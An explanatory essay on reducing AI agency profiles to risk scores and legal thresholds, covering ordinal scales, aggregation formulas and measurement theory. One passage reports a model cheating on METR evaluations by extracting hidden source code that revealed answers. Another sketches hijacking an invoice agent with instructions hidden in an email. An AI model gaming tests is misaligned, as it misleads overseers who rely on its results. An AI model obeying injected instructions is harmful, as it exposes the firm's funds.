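# Turning a Profile of AI Agency into One Risk Score or Legal Threshold

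## Agency profiles, scores and thresholds

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions to pursue a goal, with limited direction from the people it works for. Agency has several parts, and a system can have a lot of one and little of another. For example, a driverless taxi acts on the physical world without a human driver but can only drive, while a chatbot can discuss almost any subject but can't act directly on the physical world. An *agency profile* records a system's level on each of these parts, or dimensions, separately.

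Agency profiles are hard to act on. An insurer has to set a premium, a safety team with more systems than reviewers has to decide which to review first, and legislators have to define which products a statute covers. Each has a reason to reduce the profile to a single score or a threshold. Every method of doing this adds a judgment that the profile does not contain, and different methods add different judgments.

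### Four dimensions and their levels

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) presents a fully worked-out profile of agency. It compares seven definitions of an agent from computer science and draws four properties from them. *Autonomy* is the capacity to act without external direction or control. *Efficacy* is the ability to perceive an environment and have a causal effect on it. *Goal complexity* is how intricate a goal the system can form or pursue, and *generality* is how many kinds of task it can handle. Each property is rated from 0 to 5.

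The autonomy scale adapts the one that the Society of Automotive Engineers uses for self-driving cars. It describes the relation between the system and its principal, meaning the person or group (occasionally another AI system) that directs it. Software that pays a firm's invoices can illustrate the levels:

- **A.0, no autonomy.** The system depends entirely on the principal and acts only as the principal dictates. A clerk triggers every payment.
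- **A.1, restricted autonomy.** The system carries out a single automated task, such as reading the amounts off the invoices. Everything else happens under the principal's direct oversight.
- **A.2, partial autonomy.** The system carries out a range of tasks, but the clerk has to stay engaged and be ready to take over at any time.
- **A.3, intermediate autonomy.** The system does most tasks independently and still needs the principal's input on critical decisions, such as whether to pay a disputed bill.
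- **A.4, high autonomy.** The system does every task independently in certain circumstances, say for known suppliers and small sums. The principal oversees it when those circumstances do not hold.
- **A.5, full autonomy.** The system does every task without oversight or control.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not regard A.5, the top autonomy level, as a worthwhile goal, because it means the principal has lost control. They make an exception for a system whose efficacy is wholly contained, whose capabilities are limited and which is robustly aligned (reliably does what its principals intend). This exception matters for scoring because it makes their verdict on A.5 depend on the system's level on another dimension. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) is stricter, especially about systems that write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints.

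Efficacy, one of three scales, runs from E.0, for a system that only observes, to E.5, for one with comprehensive control over a physical environment. The levels in between come from a grid that combines the size of a system's effects with the kind of environment it works in.

| Level | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One specific task, with no transfer even to close relatives |
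| 2 | One goal that takes a more complex sequence of actions | A family of closely related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | A complex goal, split into subgoals that the system pursues fairly directly | Several domains that call on different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | Many subgoals to balance and put in order, some of them hard in themselves | Most domains of human cognitive work |
| 5 | All of the above, plus goals of the system's own making and vague instructions | Every human cognitive task |

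These are *ordinal levels*, numbered grades that give an order but not the distance between grades. A.4 means more autonomy than A.3, but the definitions don't establish that the step from A.3 to A.4 is as large as the step from A.1 to A.2.

The four dimensions also call for different responses from a regulator, so two systems with the same total score could need quite different rules. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account, autonomy affects how closely someone should watch the system. A system at A.1 may need only periodic review, while one at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. Efficacy affects how much harm is possible and so which safety measures to require. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check that the system is doing what people want, since a tester can compare a summary with a human one but has no such benchmark for a long plan full of trade-offs. Generality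 affects whether rules for one sector will be enough.

Researchers have not settled on this list. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) adopts the four dimensions unchanged. Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses five: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (the ability to stay consistent across memory, context and intent). *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, gives a still longer list. An earlier OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, breaks "agenticness" into goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. It also states that agenticness is not tied to physicality and that many digital systems have more of it than most robots, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel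 give physical environments the highest efficacy levels. The two schemes could easily rank a simple warehouse robot and a clever web-browsing agent in opposite orders, even before the dimensions are combined into one score.

A profile also describes a system as deployed, so the same model can have several profiles. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the system's capability and from where it operates. A developer can require a user's approval for each action a very capable model takes, which lowers the system's autonomy without changing its generality.

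### Score, tier and duty

Classifying an agent by risk usually involves three steps. First, someone combines several dimensions into a single number, called a *composite score*. Next, someone divides the range of scores into *tiers*, and the value that separates one tier from the next is a *threshold*. Finally, a legislature or government agency attaches duties to each tier.

Canada's federal government uses one questionnaire to score projects, sort them into tiers and determine which duties apply. The questionnaire covers projects that automate administrative decisions, so it does not measure agency as such, but the steps are unusually easy to see. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department answers 65 risk questions, weighted by how much each answer counts, for a maximum score of 169 points. The tool converts the score to a percentage and assigns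 one of four tiers, called impact levels: up to 25%, 26 to 50%, 51 to 75%, and 76% or more. A separate directive sets the duties. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, these include compulsory peer review at levels 2, 3 and 4.

In one of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a system that helps to prioritise active claims scored 30 points, about 18% of the current maximum, which placed it in level 1. It therefore needed no peer review or notice, and it could make decisions without direct human involvement.

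Each of the three operations can change independently. If the government lowered the first threshold from 25% to 15%, the claims system would need peer review even though the answers on its form were the same. If the government dropped peer review at level 2, many projects would no longer need it, though their scores and tiers would be unchanged. Critics of the Canadian system therefore have to specify which operation they object to. Those who think the weights are wrong object to the score. Better weights would not resolve an objection to requiring peer review at 44 points (26.0%) but not at 42 (24.9%), because that objection is to the threshold.

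The score also reflects policy, because it depends on the department's safeguards as well as the system. The tool includes a further 41 questions about precautions, and a department that earns at least 80% of the available points on them has its risk score cut by 15%. A project with 48 risk points would then fall to 40.8, or from 28% to 24%, which moves it from level 2 to level 1.

Different people want different parts of the chain from profile to score to threshold. A score is useful for comparing agents. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring an agent's agency from the internal representations of its language model, along three dimensions (preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence), and then letting insurers use the result to price risk. Insurers need more from the score than anyone else does, because they have to decide how much to raise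 a premium, and a ranking doesn't give them an amount. Lassiter and Bent also want comparison, so that researchers stop testing very different systems under the one label "agent". Separate measurements on each dimension are enough for that, without combining them.

To triage AI systems, sending some to review and letting others through, a risk manager only needs to sort them into a few groups. The British government's manual *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009) gives the example of "urgent", "less urgent" and "low priority". A system's exact score within its group doesn't change how it is handled.

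Firms want legal certainty, which means knowing in advance whether a duty applies to them. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), gives legal certainty as a reason for its draft guidance on automated decision-making, which clarifies what counts as a "solely automated" decision under a 2025 statute. It also reports that organisations' practice on "meaningful human involvement" is inconsistent. A finer scale of autonomy would not fix that by itself, because firms would still need to know where on the scale the duty begins.

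Enforcement is the one purpose that may not need a score. Shavit and colleagues argue that no clear line separates agents from other AI systems, but they still want at least one human or corporate party to answer for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. They propose agreed baseline practices for the model's developer, the company that deploys the system and the user. After an accident, an investigator would ask which of them departed from the baseline. These duties depend on each party's role, but they require agreement on what a prudent developer or user would do, much of which the white paper leaves open.

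### What a profile can rank by itself

Two profiles can be compared without a formula when one *dominates* the other, meaning that it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If a profile is written as four numbers, for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality in that order, then (3,4,3,3) dominates (3,3,3,3). Anyone who accepts these levels must accept that the first system has more agency, whatever relative importance they give the dimensions. If one profile dominates a second and the second dominates a third, the first also dominates the third.

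We can conclude that the dominating system is also *riskier* only if more of each dimension means more risk, whatever the levels of the others. That assumption seems safe for efficacy. It is less obvious for goal complexity, since a controller that can balance several aims might do less damage than one that pursues a single aim regardless of the consequences.

The larger problem is that "in practice, dominance is rare" (*Multi-criteria analysis*). Six levels on four dimensions allow 6⁴ = 1,296 profiles. Suppose two are drawn at random. On any one dimension, the first is at least as high as the second in 21 of the 36 possible pairs of levels, a chance of 7/12. The chance that this happens on all four dimensions is (7/12)⁴, or about 11.6%. Subtracting the 1-in-1,296 chance that the profiles are identical, then doubling the result because either system could be the higher one, gives about 23%.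 Dominance therefore leaves about 77% of pairs unranked. With a fifth dimension, as in Lassiter and Bent's list, it ranks only about 13% of pairs.

Capabilities tend to rise together in real systems, unlike in random draws, so dominance can order more of the pairs. Among the four real systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profiled, it orders three of the six pairs, which is not enough to rank all four.

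To rank the rest, somebody has to decide how much of one dimension makes up for how much of another, or which dimension takes priority, and people often do this without noticing. *Multi-criteria analysis* describes two common misuses of a table of levels. One is to add across the row, which assumes without justification that every criterion matters equally. The other is to pick out options with a very strong or weak level on some criterion, which assumes that this criterion matters most and requires a cut-off that may be arbitrary. The manual advises government analysts against using 0-to-100 scales in a table they do not intend to weight, because such scales encourage readers to add up the scores. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* likewise puts weighting before the calculation of an overall value.

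### Three invented systems

Three imaginary systems make the problem concrete. None of them exists, and the levels are stipulated.

The *power-grid controller* (5,5,1,1) runs a regional electricity network with no human oversight. It has one goal, to keep supply matched to demand, and it can do nothing else. The *office assistant* (3,3,3,3) handles email, documents and bookings, and asks its user about anything critical. The *research adviser* (1,1,5,5) can work on any intellectual problem, including vaguely stated ones, but only answers questions and has no means of acting on the answers. (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grid would probably give the adviser an efficacy of at least 2, since it can influence the world through the people who read it. The 1 keeps the arithmetic simple.)

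None of the three dominates another. The controller is higher than the assistant on autonomy and efficacy but lower on the other two dimensions. The adviser is lower than both on autonomy and efficacy but higher than both on the other two.

Three simple formulas can turn the four levels into one score. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the levels divided by four. The geometric mean is the fourth root of their product. The maximum is the highest level. All three treat the levels to some degree as ordinary numbers, which is not strictly justified because the levels are ordinal.

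| System | Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-grid controller | (5,5,1,1) | 12 ÷ 4 = 3.0 | ⁴√(5×5×1×1) = ⁴√25 ≈ 2.24 | 5 |
| Office assistant | (3,3,3,3) | 12 ÷ 4 = 3.0 | ⁴√(3×3×3×3) = ⁴√81 = 3.00 | 3 |
| Research adviser | (1,1,5,5) | 12 ÷ 4 = 3.0 | ⁴√(1×1×5×5) = ⁴√25 ≈ 2.24 | 5 |

The arithmetic mean gives the systems the same score because a high level on one dimension offsets an equally low level on another. The geometric mean ranks the office assistant first, since a small factor lowers the whole product. It suits someone who believes that agency becomes dangerous only when its dimensions are combined. Someone who believes that one extreme level is dangerous enough would prefer the maximum, which ranks the office assistant last.

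When a law sets a threshold on the score, the scoring method affects which systems have legal duties. If strict duties begin at 2.5, they apply to all three systems under the arithmetic mean or the maximum. Under the geometric mean they apply only to the office assistant, and the unsupervised grid controller is exempt. If the threshold is 4 instead, the duties apply to the controller and the adviser under the maximum, and to none of the systems under either mean.

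Most people would probably worry about the controller first, but none of the three formulas ranks it alone in first place. The controller and the adviser have the same four numbers in a different order, so any formula that treats the dimensions alike must give them the same score. To rank the controller higher, a scorer has to give autonomy and efficacy more weight than goal complexity and generality, and justify that weighting with evidence about how systems cause harm.

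## Why ordinal levels of autonomy cannot simply be averaged

Averaging the four dimensions of an agency profile assumes equal steps between levels, which ordinal levels don't guarantee. Even with the right weights, the average can put two systems in either order, depending on which numbers label the levels.

### Four types of scale

The usual rules about which numbers can be averaged go back to a dispute in psychology. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured. Its members never agreed, mainly because they meant different things by measurement. In response, *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) distinguished four types of scale by how freely their numbers can be replaced with other numbers.

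| Scale | What the numbers record | Permitted relabelling | Example | Summaries it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Whether two things are the same | Any that keeps different things different | Numbers on football shirts | Counts, most common class |
| Ordinal | Order | Any that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | Order and distance | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Celsius and Fahrenheit | Mean, standard deviation |
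| Ratio | Order, distance and ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, weight | Coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) |

Each type of scale also allows the summaries in the rows above it.

Temperature shows why the relabelling matters. If it is 10 °C on Monday and 20 °C on Tuesday, Tuesday looks twice as warm. In Fahrenheit the temperatures are 50 and 68, and Tuesday looks only 1.36 times as warm, so "twice as warm" depends on the unit. But if one week is warmer on average than another in Celsius, it is also warmer on average in Fahrenheit. *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) calls a statement *meaningful* if no permitted relabelling changes whether it is true.

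Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels are ordinal, so any relabelling that keeps their order is permitted. Labelling the six levels 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 records the same facts as labelling them 0 to 5.

### The same systems in a different order

The power-grid controller (5,5,1,1) and the office assistant (3,3,3,3) have the same arithmetic mean under the ordinary labels. Of two other sets of labels, each applied to all four dimensions, one gives the controller the higher mean and the other gives the assistant the higher mean.

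| Labels for levels 0 to 5 | Controller's mean | Assistant's mean | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | (5+5+1+1) ÷ 4 = 3.0 | 3.0 | Neither |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | (7+7+1+1) ÷ 4 = 4.0 | 3.0 | Controller |
| 0, 1, 3, 4, 4.5, 5 | (5+5+1+1) ÷ 4 = 3.0 | 4.0 | Assistant |

Either new set of labels could be reasonable. The set ending in 7 suits someone who thinks the top level is far above the others, while the other set suits someone who thinks most of the increase happens by level 3. If strict legal duties began at a mean of 3.5, they would apply only to the controller under the first set and only to the assistant under the second.

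Let v₁, v₃ and v₅ be the labels of levels 1, 3 and 5. The controller's mean is (v₅ + v₁)/2 and the assistant's is v₃, so the controller comes first exactly when the distance from level 3 to level 5 (v₅ − v₃) is larger than the distance from level 1 to level 3 (v₃ − v₁). The level definitions leave open which distance is larger, so the ranking depends on the choice of labels. The ordinary labels are no more neutral than the others, since they produce a tie by making the two distances equal.

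The geometric mean has the same problem. With the ordinary labels, the assistant has the higher geometric mean, 3.00 to 2.24. Changing the top label from 5 to 10 raises the controller's to ⁴√(10×10×1×1) ≈ 3.16, which puts the controller ahead.

### Summaries that depend only on order

Relabelling the levels doesn't change which profile has the higher maximum, as long as the labels keep their order. The controller's maximum is therefore higher than the assistant's under all the labels above. The same holds for the minimum, the second-highest level and any other position in the sorted list. Marichal and Mesiar also prove a converse for scales without fixed end points. Suppose a score treats all dimensions alike, never falls when a level rises, and equals the common level when all the levels are the same. Such a score gives meaningful comparisons only if it is the level at a fixed position in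 the sorted list.

The median is one of these positions when the number of dimensions is odd. With four dimensions there are two middle levels, and the usual practice of taking their midpoint has the same problems as averaging all four. The controller's sorted levels are 1, 1, 5, 5. Taking the lower middle level gives it a 1 and ranks it below the assistant, while taking the higher gives it a 5 and ranks it above. Lassiter and Bent's five-dimensional profile avoids this problem because it has a single middle level.

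Even taking the maximum requires levels on different dimensions to be comparable. So far each new set of labels has applied to all four dimensions, but the definitions give no reason beyond the shared numeral to treat A.3, where a system consults its principal on critical decisions, as equal to GC.3, where it splits a complex goal into subgoals. If someone relabels goal complexity alone as 0, 1, 2, 8, 9, 10, the assistant's maximum becomes 8 while the controller's stays at 5, which reverses their order.

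The tests that researchers use don't share a common unit either. Lassiter and Bent's survey of ways to measure agents lists a navigation score that runs from 0 to 1, in which a success counts for less if the agent took a detour. It also lists a tool-use index that can fall to −1 if the agent keeps misusing its tools. Both belong to the same dimension, environmental interaction, but there is no obvious way to convert one into the other.

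Marichal and Mesiar report that if each dimension can be relabelled independently, a continuous score has to depend on one dimension alone. Dominance can still be used, because it compares autonomy only with autonomy and efficacy only with efficacy, but it leaves many pairs of systems unranked.

A regulator can still combine dimensions with a table that assigns a risk class to each combination of levels. The table refers to the levels by their definitions, so renumbering them doesn't affect the result. For two dimensions with six levels each, such a table can be filled with six classes in 6³⁶, or about 10²⁸, ways. By contrast, Marichal and Mesiar count only four formulas for two dimensions that work regardless of the labels on a shared scale without fixed end points: the first level, the second level, the smaller of the two and the larger. However, someone has to justify every cell of the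 table, and a table for all four dimensions has 1,296 cells.

### How researchers score autonomy

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They illustrate the levels with one agent and one research request about generative AI in the United States. An operator plans the work, and the agent suggests search queries or summarises a report on request. A collaborator and the agent plan and work in parallel, and the collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and carries out the work and asks for feedback, and the user may have no way to take direct control.

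These steps differ in kind, since the first lets the agent share in the planning and the second can remove the user's ability to take over. It is hard to see what unit would measure both. Feng and colleagues propose using the levels in third-party certificates that describe an agent's behavior to other developers and agents. This use doesn't require a common unit, because a certificate can list "level 3" without averaging it with anything.

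*A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) converts a numerical score into levels. The method compares a machine's observed actions with a table of human behaviour and computes an edit distance, roughly the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. A score from 0.0 to 1.9 means level 1 on a scale like the one for self-driving cars, 2.0 to 2.9 means level 2, and so on up to level 5. The first band is almost twice as wide as the others, so equal differences in score don't correspond to equal differences in level. Pittman also mentions a more basic objection from Bradshaw and colleagues, who regard discrete levels of autonomy as meaningless at best.

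*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) rates a system from 0 ("dormant") to 5 ("sovereign") on each of seven dimensions and takes the mean of the seven levels as a composite score. It does this once for the system's behaviour while someone is using it (the active band) and once for its behaviour while idle (the ambient band).

| System | Active levels | Active composite | Ambient composite |
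|---|---|---|---|
| Airi | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes Agent | 3, 2, 4, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus | 3, 2, 4, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code | 3, 1, 4, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | 1, 2, 3, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.57 | 0.86 |

(The levels are for cognitive autonomy, temporal persistence, environmental agency, social agency, creative agency, self-awareness and goal formation, in that order.)

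Presgraves concedes that the averages assume equal gaps between levels and equal weights for the dimensions, and that nobody has established either. In this case, the assumption about gaps has little effect on the ranking. If we sort each system's active levels from lowest to highest, the system with the higher composite is at least as high at every position. It would therefore still rank higher if we gave the levels different numbers in the same order, as long as we used the same numbers for all seven dimensions.

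The order of Claude Code and Siri is less secure because it depends on comparing different dimensions. Siri is one level higher on temporal persistence, which covers memory and continuity between sessions, while Claude Code is ahead on four other dimensions by a total of five levels. If that one level of persistence counts for more than the other five levels together, Siri should come first. The sizes of the differences between scores are even less reliable than the order. Hermes Agent's ambient composite is about three times Claude Code's, but assigning different numbers to the levels would change that ratio, so it doesn't show that Hermes Agent is three times as autonomous when idle.

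The scores also call for caution because one person, Presgraves, made all the ratings. Presgraves developed Airi, the top-scoring system, and rated it after about eleven months of interaction, whereas the other five ratings rest mainly on public documentation. Airi's high ambient levels also depend on a disputable decision. A timer regularly wakes the system, and Presgraves treats the timer as a source of computing time, not as a schedule that the system follows. A rater who disagreed would cap the affected dimensions at 2. If that covers all six ambient dimensions where Airi has a 4, its composite falls from 3.86 to 2.14, so the second decimal place probably means little.

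Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to rate the risk and autonomy of 998,481 tool calls (single actions by an agent, such as running code or sending a message) from 1 to 10, then averaged the ratings within groups of similar actions. Moving metallic sodium and reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 and 7.7. Many of the riskiest actions were probably tests, and the researchers could not tell whether the trades really took place.

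Anthropic averaged many actions on one scale and plotted risk and autonomy on separate axes, so these means don't require risk to be comparable with autonomy, as a composite score would. They still require equal gaps between adjacent levels. Suppose nine actions in a group of ten have a risk of 1 and the other has a risk of 10. The group's mean is 1.9, slightly below that of a group in which every action has a risk of 2. If the worst outcome should be labeled 100 instead of 10, the first group's mean rises to 10.9, far above the second's. Anthropic didn't define strict criteria for each level, and treats the scores as comparative indicators, not precise measurements.

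The proportions in the same research avoid this problem because counting cases in a category requires only a nominal scale. Anthropic found that 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and that 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. The counts can still be wrong if Claude misclassifies cases, and manual checks showed that it sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

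### When averaging might be justified

Psychologists routinely average ordinal ratings. Stevens thought that, strictly, they should not, but he allowed a "pragmatic sanction" because the practice often leads to fruitful results. He added that the means are wrong to the extent that the gaps between successive levels are unequal. Some statisticians reject his rules more thoroughly. Velleman and Wilkinson argue in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that people who apply his four scale types today ignore both the early criticisms and several decades of progress in data analysis.

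The pragmatic defence is strongest when two systems differ greatly. For example, (5,5,5,1) has a mean of 4.0 and (2,2,2,2) has a mean of 2.0. Neither dominates the other, so new labels could in principle reverse their order, but only if the step from level 1 to level 2 were more than three times the distance from level 2 to level 5. Few people would defend such labels. A careful scorer could try every set of labels that someone might seriously defend and report only the rankings that hold under all of them. This would exclude any ranking of the controller against the assistant, since a modest change in the labels can determine which one scores higher.

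Another option is to estimate the gaps. *Item response models*, which psychologists use to analyse exams, place test-takers and questions on a common scale. In the simplest of them, the Rasch model, a test-taker with ability θ passes a question of difficulty b with probability

P = e^(θ−b) / (1 + e^(θ−b)).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of passing is 50%, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by about 2.7, whatever the starting point. That gives the units a constant meaning, which ordinal levels lack. The Autonomous Agency Scale has a pass-or-fail test for each level from 1 to 5 on each dimension, 35 in all, so researchers could fit this kind of model to it. They would need far more than six systems, and preferably several raters. They would also have to check that a single underlying trait explains the results. If some systems reliably do better on persistence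 and others on tool use, as Siri and Claude Code seem to, one trait won't be enough and the researchers will still need a profile.

*Additive conjoint measurement*, which Debreu introduced in 1960 and Luce and Tukey in 1964, is closer to what a risk score requires. It starts from an ordering of whole combinations, such as judgments about which pairs of autonomy and efficacy levels are riskier. It then asks whether we can assign a number f to each autonomy level and a number g to each efficacy level so that the sums f + g reproduce the ordering. If so, adding these numbers is justified, and the differences between them give the distances between levels that the ordinal scales lack.

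An additive score can represent a risk ordering only if the ordering passes several tests. One is *independence*, which requires that if A.5 is riskier than A.1 at one level of efficacy, it is riskier at every level. This could easily fail for agents. Supervision may make no difference to the risk from a system that can only observe (E.0), but a large difference at E.5. No additive score can represent that, because f(5) − f(1), the amount the score rises from A.1 to A.5, would have to be both zero and positive.

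Another test, *double cancellation*, catches less obvious inconsistencies. Suppose experts judge (autonomy 2, efficacy 3) to be at least as risky as (3,1), and (3,4) to be at least as risky as (5,3). If risks add up, then f(2) + g(3) ≥ f(3) + g(1) and f(3) + g(4) ≥ f(5) + g(3). Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves f(2) + g(4) ≥ f(5) + g(1). So if the experts don't also judge (2,4) to be at least as risky as (5,1), no choice of f and g will fit their judgments.

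Passing these tests still might not determine the size of the gaps between levels. The classical theory also assumes that the levels are fine enough for a change on one dimension to match any change on the other, which six coarse levels can't guarantee. With finitely many levels, different sets of numbers may fit the same ordering, and *Unique finite conjoint measurement* treats their uniqueness as a problem in its own right. Gathering the judgments would also take work, since even two dimensions with six levels each give 36 combinations and 630 pairs to compare.

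### Measuring autonomy in hours

A scale can be ordinal because the measuring procedure is crude. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which ones scratch which others, but other methods measure hardness on ratio scales, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. We might hope to measure autonomy on a ratio scale too, and the best-known attempt comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

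METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled human. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% *time horizon*. Hours form a ratio scale, so it is valid to average task lengths or call one twice another. But these lengths still rest on estimates. When METR (2026) updated its set of tasks in January, it changed the human time estimates for 26 of them and increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

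The estimated time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends on a judgment about how to count attempts in which the model cheated. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
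|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None reported |

The highest figure is more than 23 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs of the same model. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

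Even measurements in the same unit may measure different things. Anthropic also measures autonomy in time, as how long Claude Code works before it stops or a user interrupts it. It found that 99.9% of these stretches lasted less than about 42 minutes, even though METR had estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic measured elapsed time, while METR measured how long the task would take a human, so the figures don't conflict. A faster model would lower Anthropic's figure without changing METR's. Presgraves adds that a time horizon shows how much a system can do once someone has instructed it, not whether it would act without instructions.

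A time horizon in hours is still hard to turn into a risk score because it measures the length of tasks, not danger. Going from one hour to two adds as much time as going from 20 hours to 21, but it may add much more risk, or much less. An insurer who used the time horizon to set a premium would have to decide how much each extra hour should add to it.

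## Adding or multiplying autonomy, capability and access

Even if every dimension had a sound numerical scale, a risk manager would still have to choose between adding the numbers and multiplying them. The right choice depends on how the dimensions cause harm. Autonomy, *capability* (what an agent is able to do) and *access* (the tools and permissions it has) are especially useful for working this out. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile, access is part of efficacy, while capability affects efficacy, goal complexity and generality.

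### Chains, separate harms and independent routes

Suppose an attacker hijacks a firm's invoice-paying agent and orders it to move money out of the firm's bank account. The theft succeeds only if the agent can use the bank's website, has the login and gets the transfer past the clerk who checks payments. If the chances of meeting these conditions are 50%, 100% and 10%, the chance of a theft is 0.5 × 1 × 0.1 = 5%. Multiplying fits because the theft needs all three, so without the login the chance is zero, however capable the agent is.

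The links don't have to be independent, but each probability has to be conditional on the earlier links. The clerk's 10% must be the rate for transfers by an agent good enough to work the bank's website. If the firm measured it on clumsy attempts, and capable agents disguise their transfers better, 5% is too low.

Adding works for harms that arise separately. If the firm expects to lose £3,000 a year to duplicate payments and £2,000 to leaked supplier data, it expects to lose £5,000 in total. Fixing the leak would still leave the £3,000 loss from duplicate payments.

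A third form fits a harm that can happen by either of two independent routes. Say an attacker can take over the agent with instructions hidden in an email, which works 10% of the time, or with a stolen password, which works 20% of the time. Both routes fail with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, so at least one works with probability 28%. For routes with probabilities a and b, the formula is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which equals a + b − ab. The result is close to a + b when both probabilities are small. When they are large, the sum can exceed 100%. For example, 60% and 70% add up to 130%, while the formula gives 88%.

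| Form | When it fits | What is left if a falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| a × b | The harm needs both | 0 |
| a + b | Each causes its own harm | b |
| 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | Either is enough for the same harm | b |

A real agent usually needs more than one of these forms. The research adviser (1,1,5,5) can't act on the world, so the chain that runs through its own actions is broken. It can still give someone dangerous advice. Let c, x and a be the chances of the capability, access and autonomy links in the first chain, d the chance of dangerous advice and p the chance that a reader follows it. If the two chains are independent, the risk of harm is

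1 − (1 − cxa)(1 − dp).

With no access, x is 0 and the risk is still dp. Someone who multiplied the adviser's levels together would miss it.

Capability can also lower risk. A more capable agent is more useful to a thief, but it probably makes fewer duplicate payments. A single formula in which capability always raises risk is wrong for ordinary mistakes, whether it adds or multiplies.

### What a change of scale can remove

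People often multiply because they believe the factors make each other worse. Whether the factors do so can depend on whether effects are measured as differences or ratios. Suppose testers find that an agent causes harm in 1% of sessions when its autonomy and access are both low, 3% when only its autonomy is high and 4% when only its access is broad. If the effects add, the rate when autonomy is high and access is broad should be 6% (the 1% baseline plus 2 and 3 percentage points). If they multiply, it should be 12% (1% × 3 × 4).

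Say the testers find 12%. In percentage points, the factors reinforce each other, since broad access adds 3 points at low autonomy and 9 points at high autonomy. In ratios they don't, since broad access quadruples the risk either way. Both descriptions are correct because a product becomes a sum on a logarithmic scale:

log(a × b) = log a + log b.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) combines ten capability scores, including autonomy, planning and embodiment, using a weighted geometric mean. This is the same as taking a weighted average of the scores' logarithms and exponentiating the result.

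When a score is used to rank systems, the choice between adding and multiplying may only be a choice of how to label the levels. Multiplying levels labelled 1, 2, 4 and 8 produces the same ranking as adding levels labelled 0, 1, 2 and 3.

Relabelling can't make risk additive when the effect of one factor reverses depending on another. For example, more autonomy might raise the risk when the supervisor is an expert and lower it when the supervisor is tired and keeps overruling good decisions. It also can't do this when double cancellation fails, or when an effect disappears, as the effect of supervision does on a system that can only observe. So when the aim is only to rank systems, the main advantage of a product over a sum is that a zero in one factor removes the effect of the others.

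### Products need a true zero

Adding scores requires equal steps between levels, and multiplying them also requires a fixed zero that means the factor is absent. For example, if two factors have levels numbered 1 to 5, a system at levels 5 and 1 scores 5 × 1 = 5, and a system at levels 2 and 2 scores 2 × 2 = 4. If we number the same levels 0 to 4, the first system scores 4 × 0 = 0 and the second scores 1 × 1 = 1, so the order reverses. Addition ranks the first system higher under both numberings, by 6 to 4 and then by 4 to 2.

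Whether the lowest level is a true zero depends on what an agent at that level can do. An agent with no network connection can't send an email, but an agent at A.1 (restricted autonomy) still carries out one task by itself, so its autonomy is not zero.

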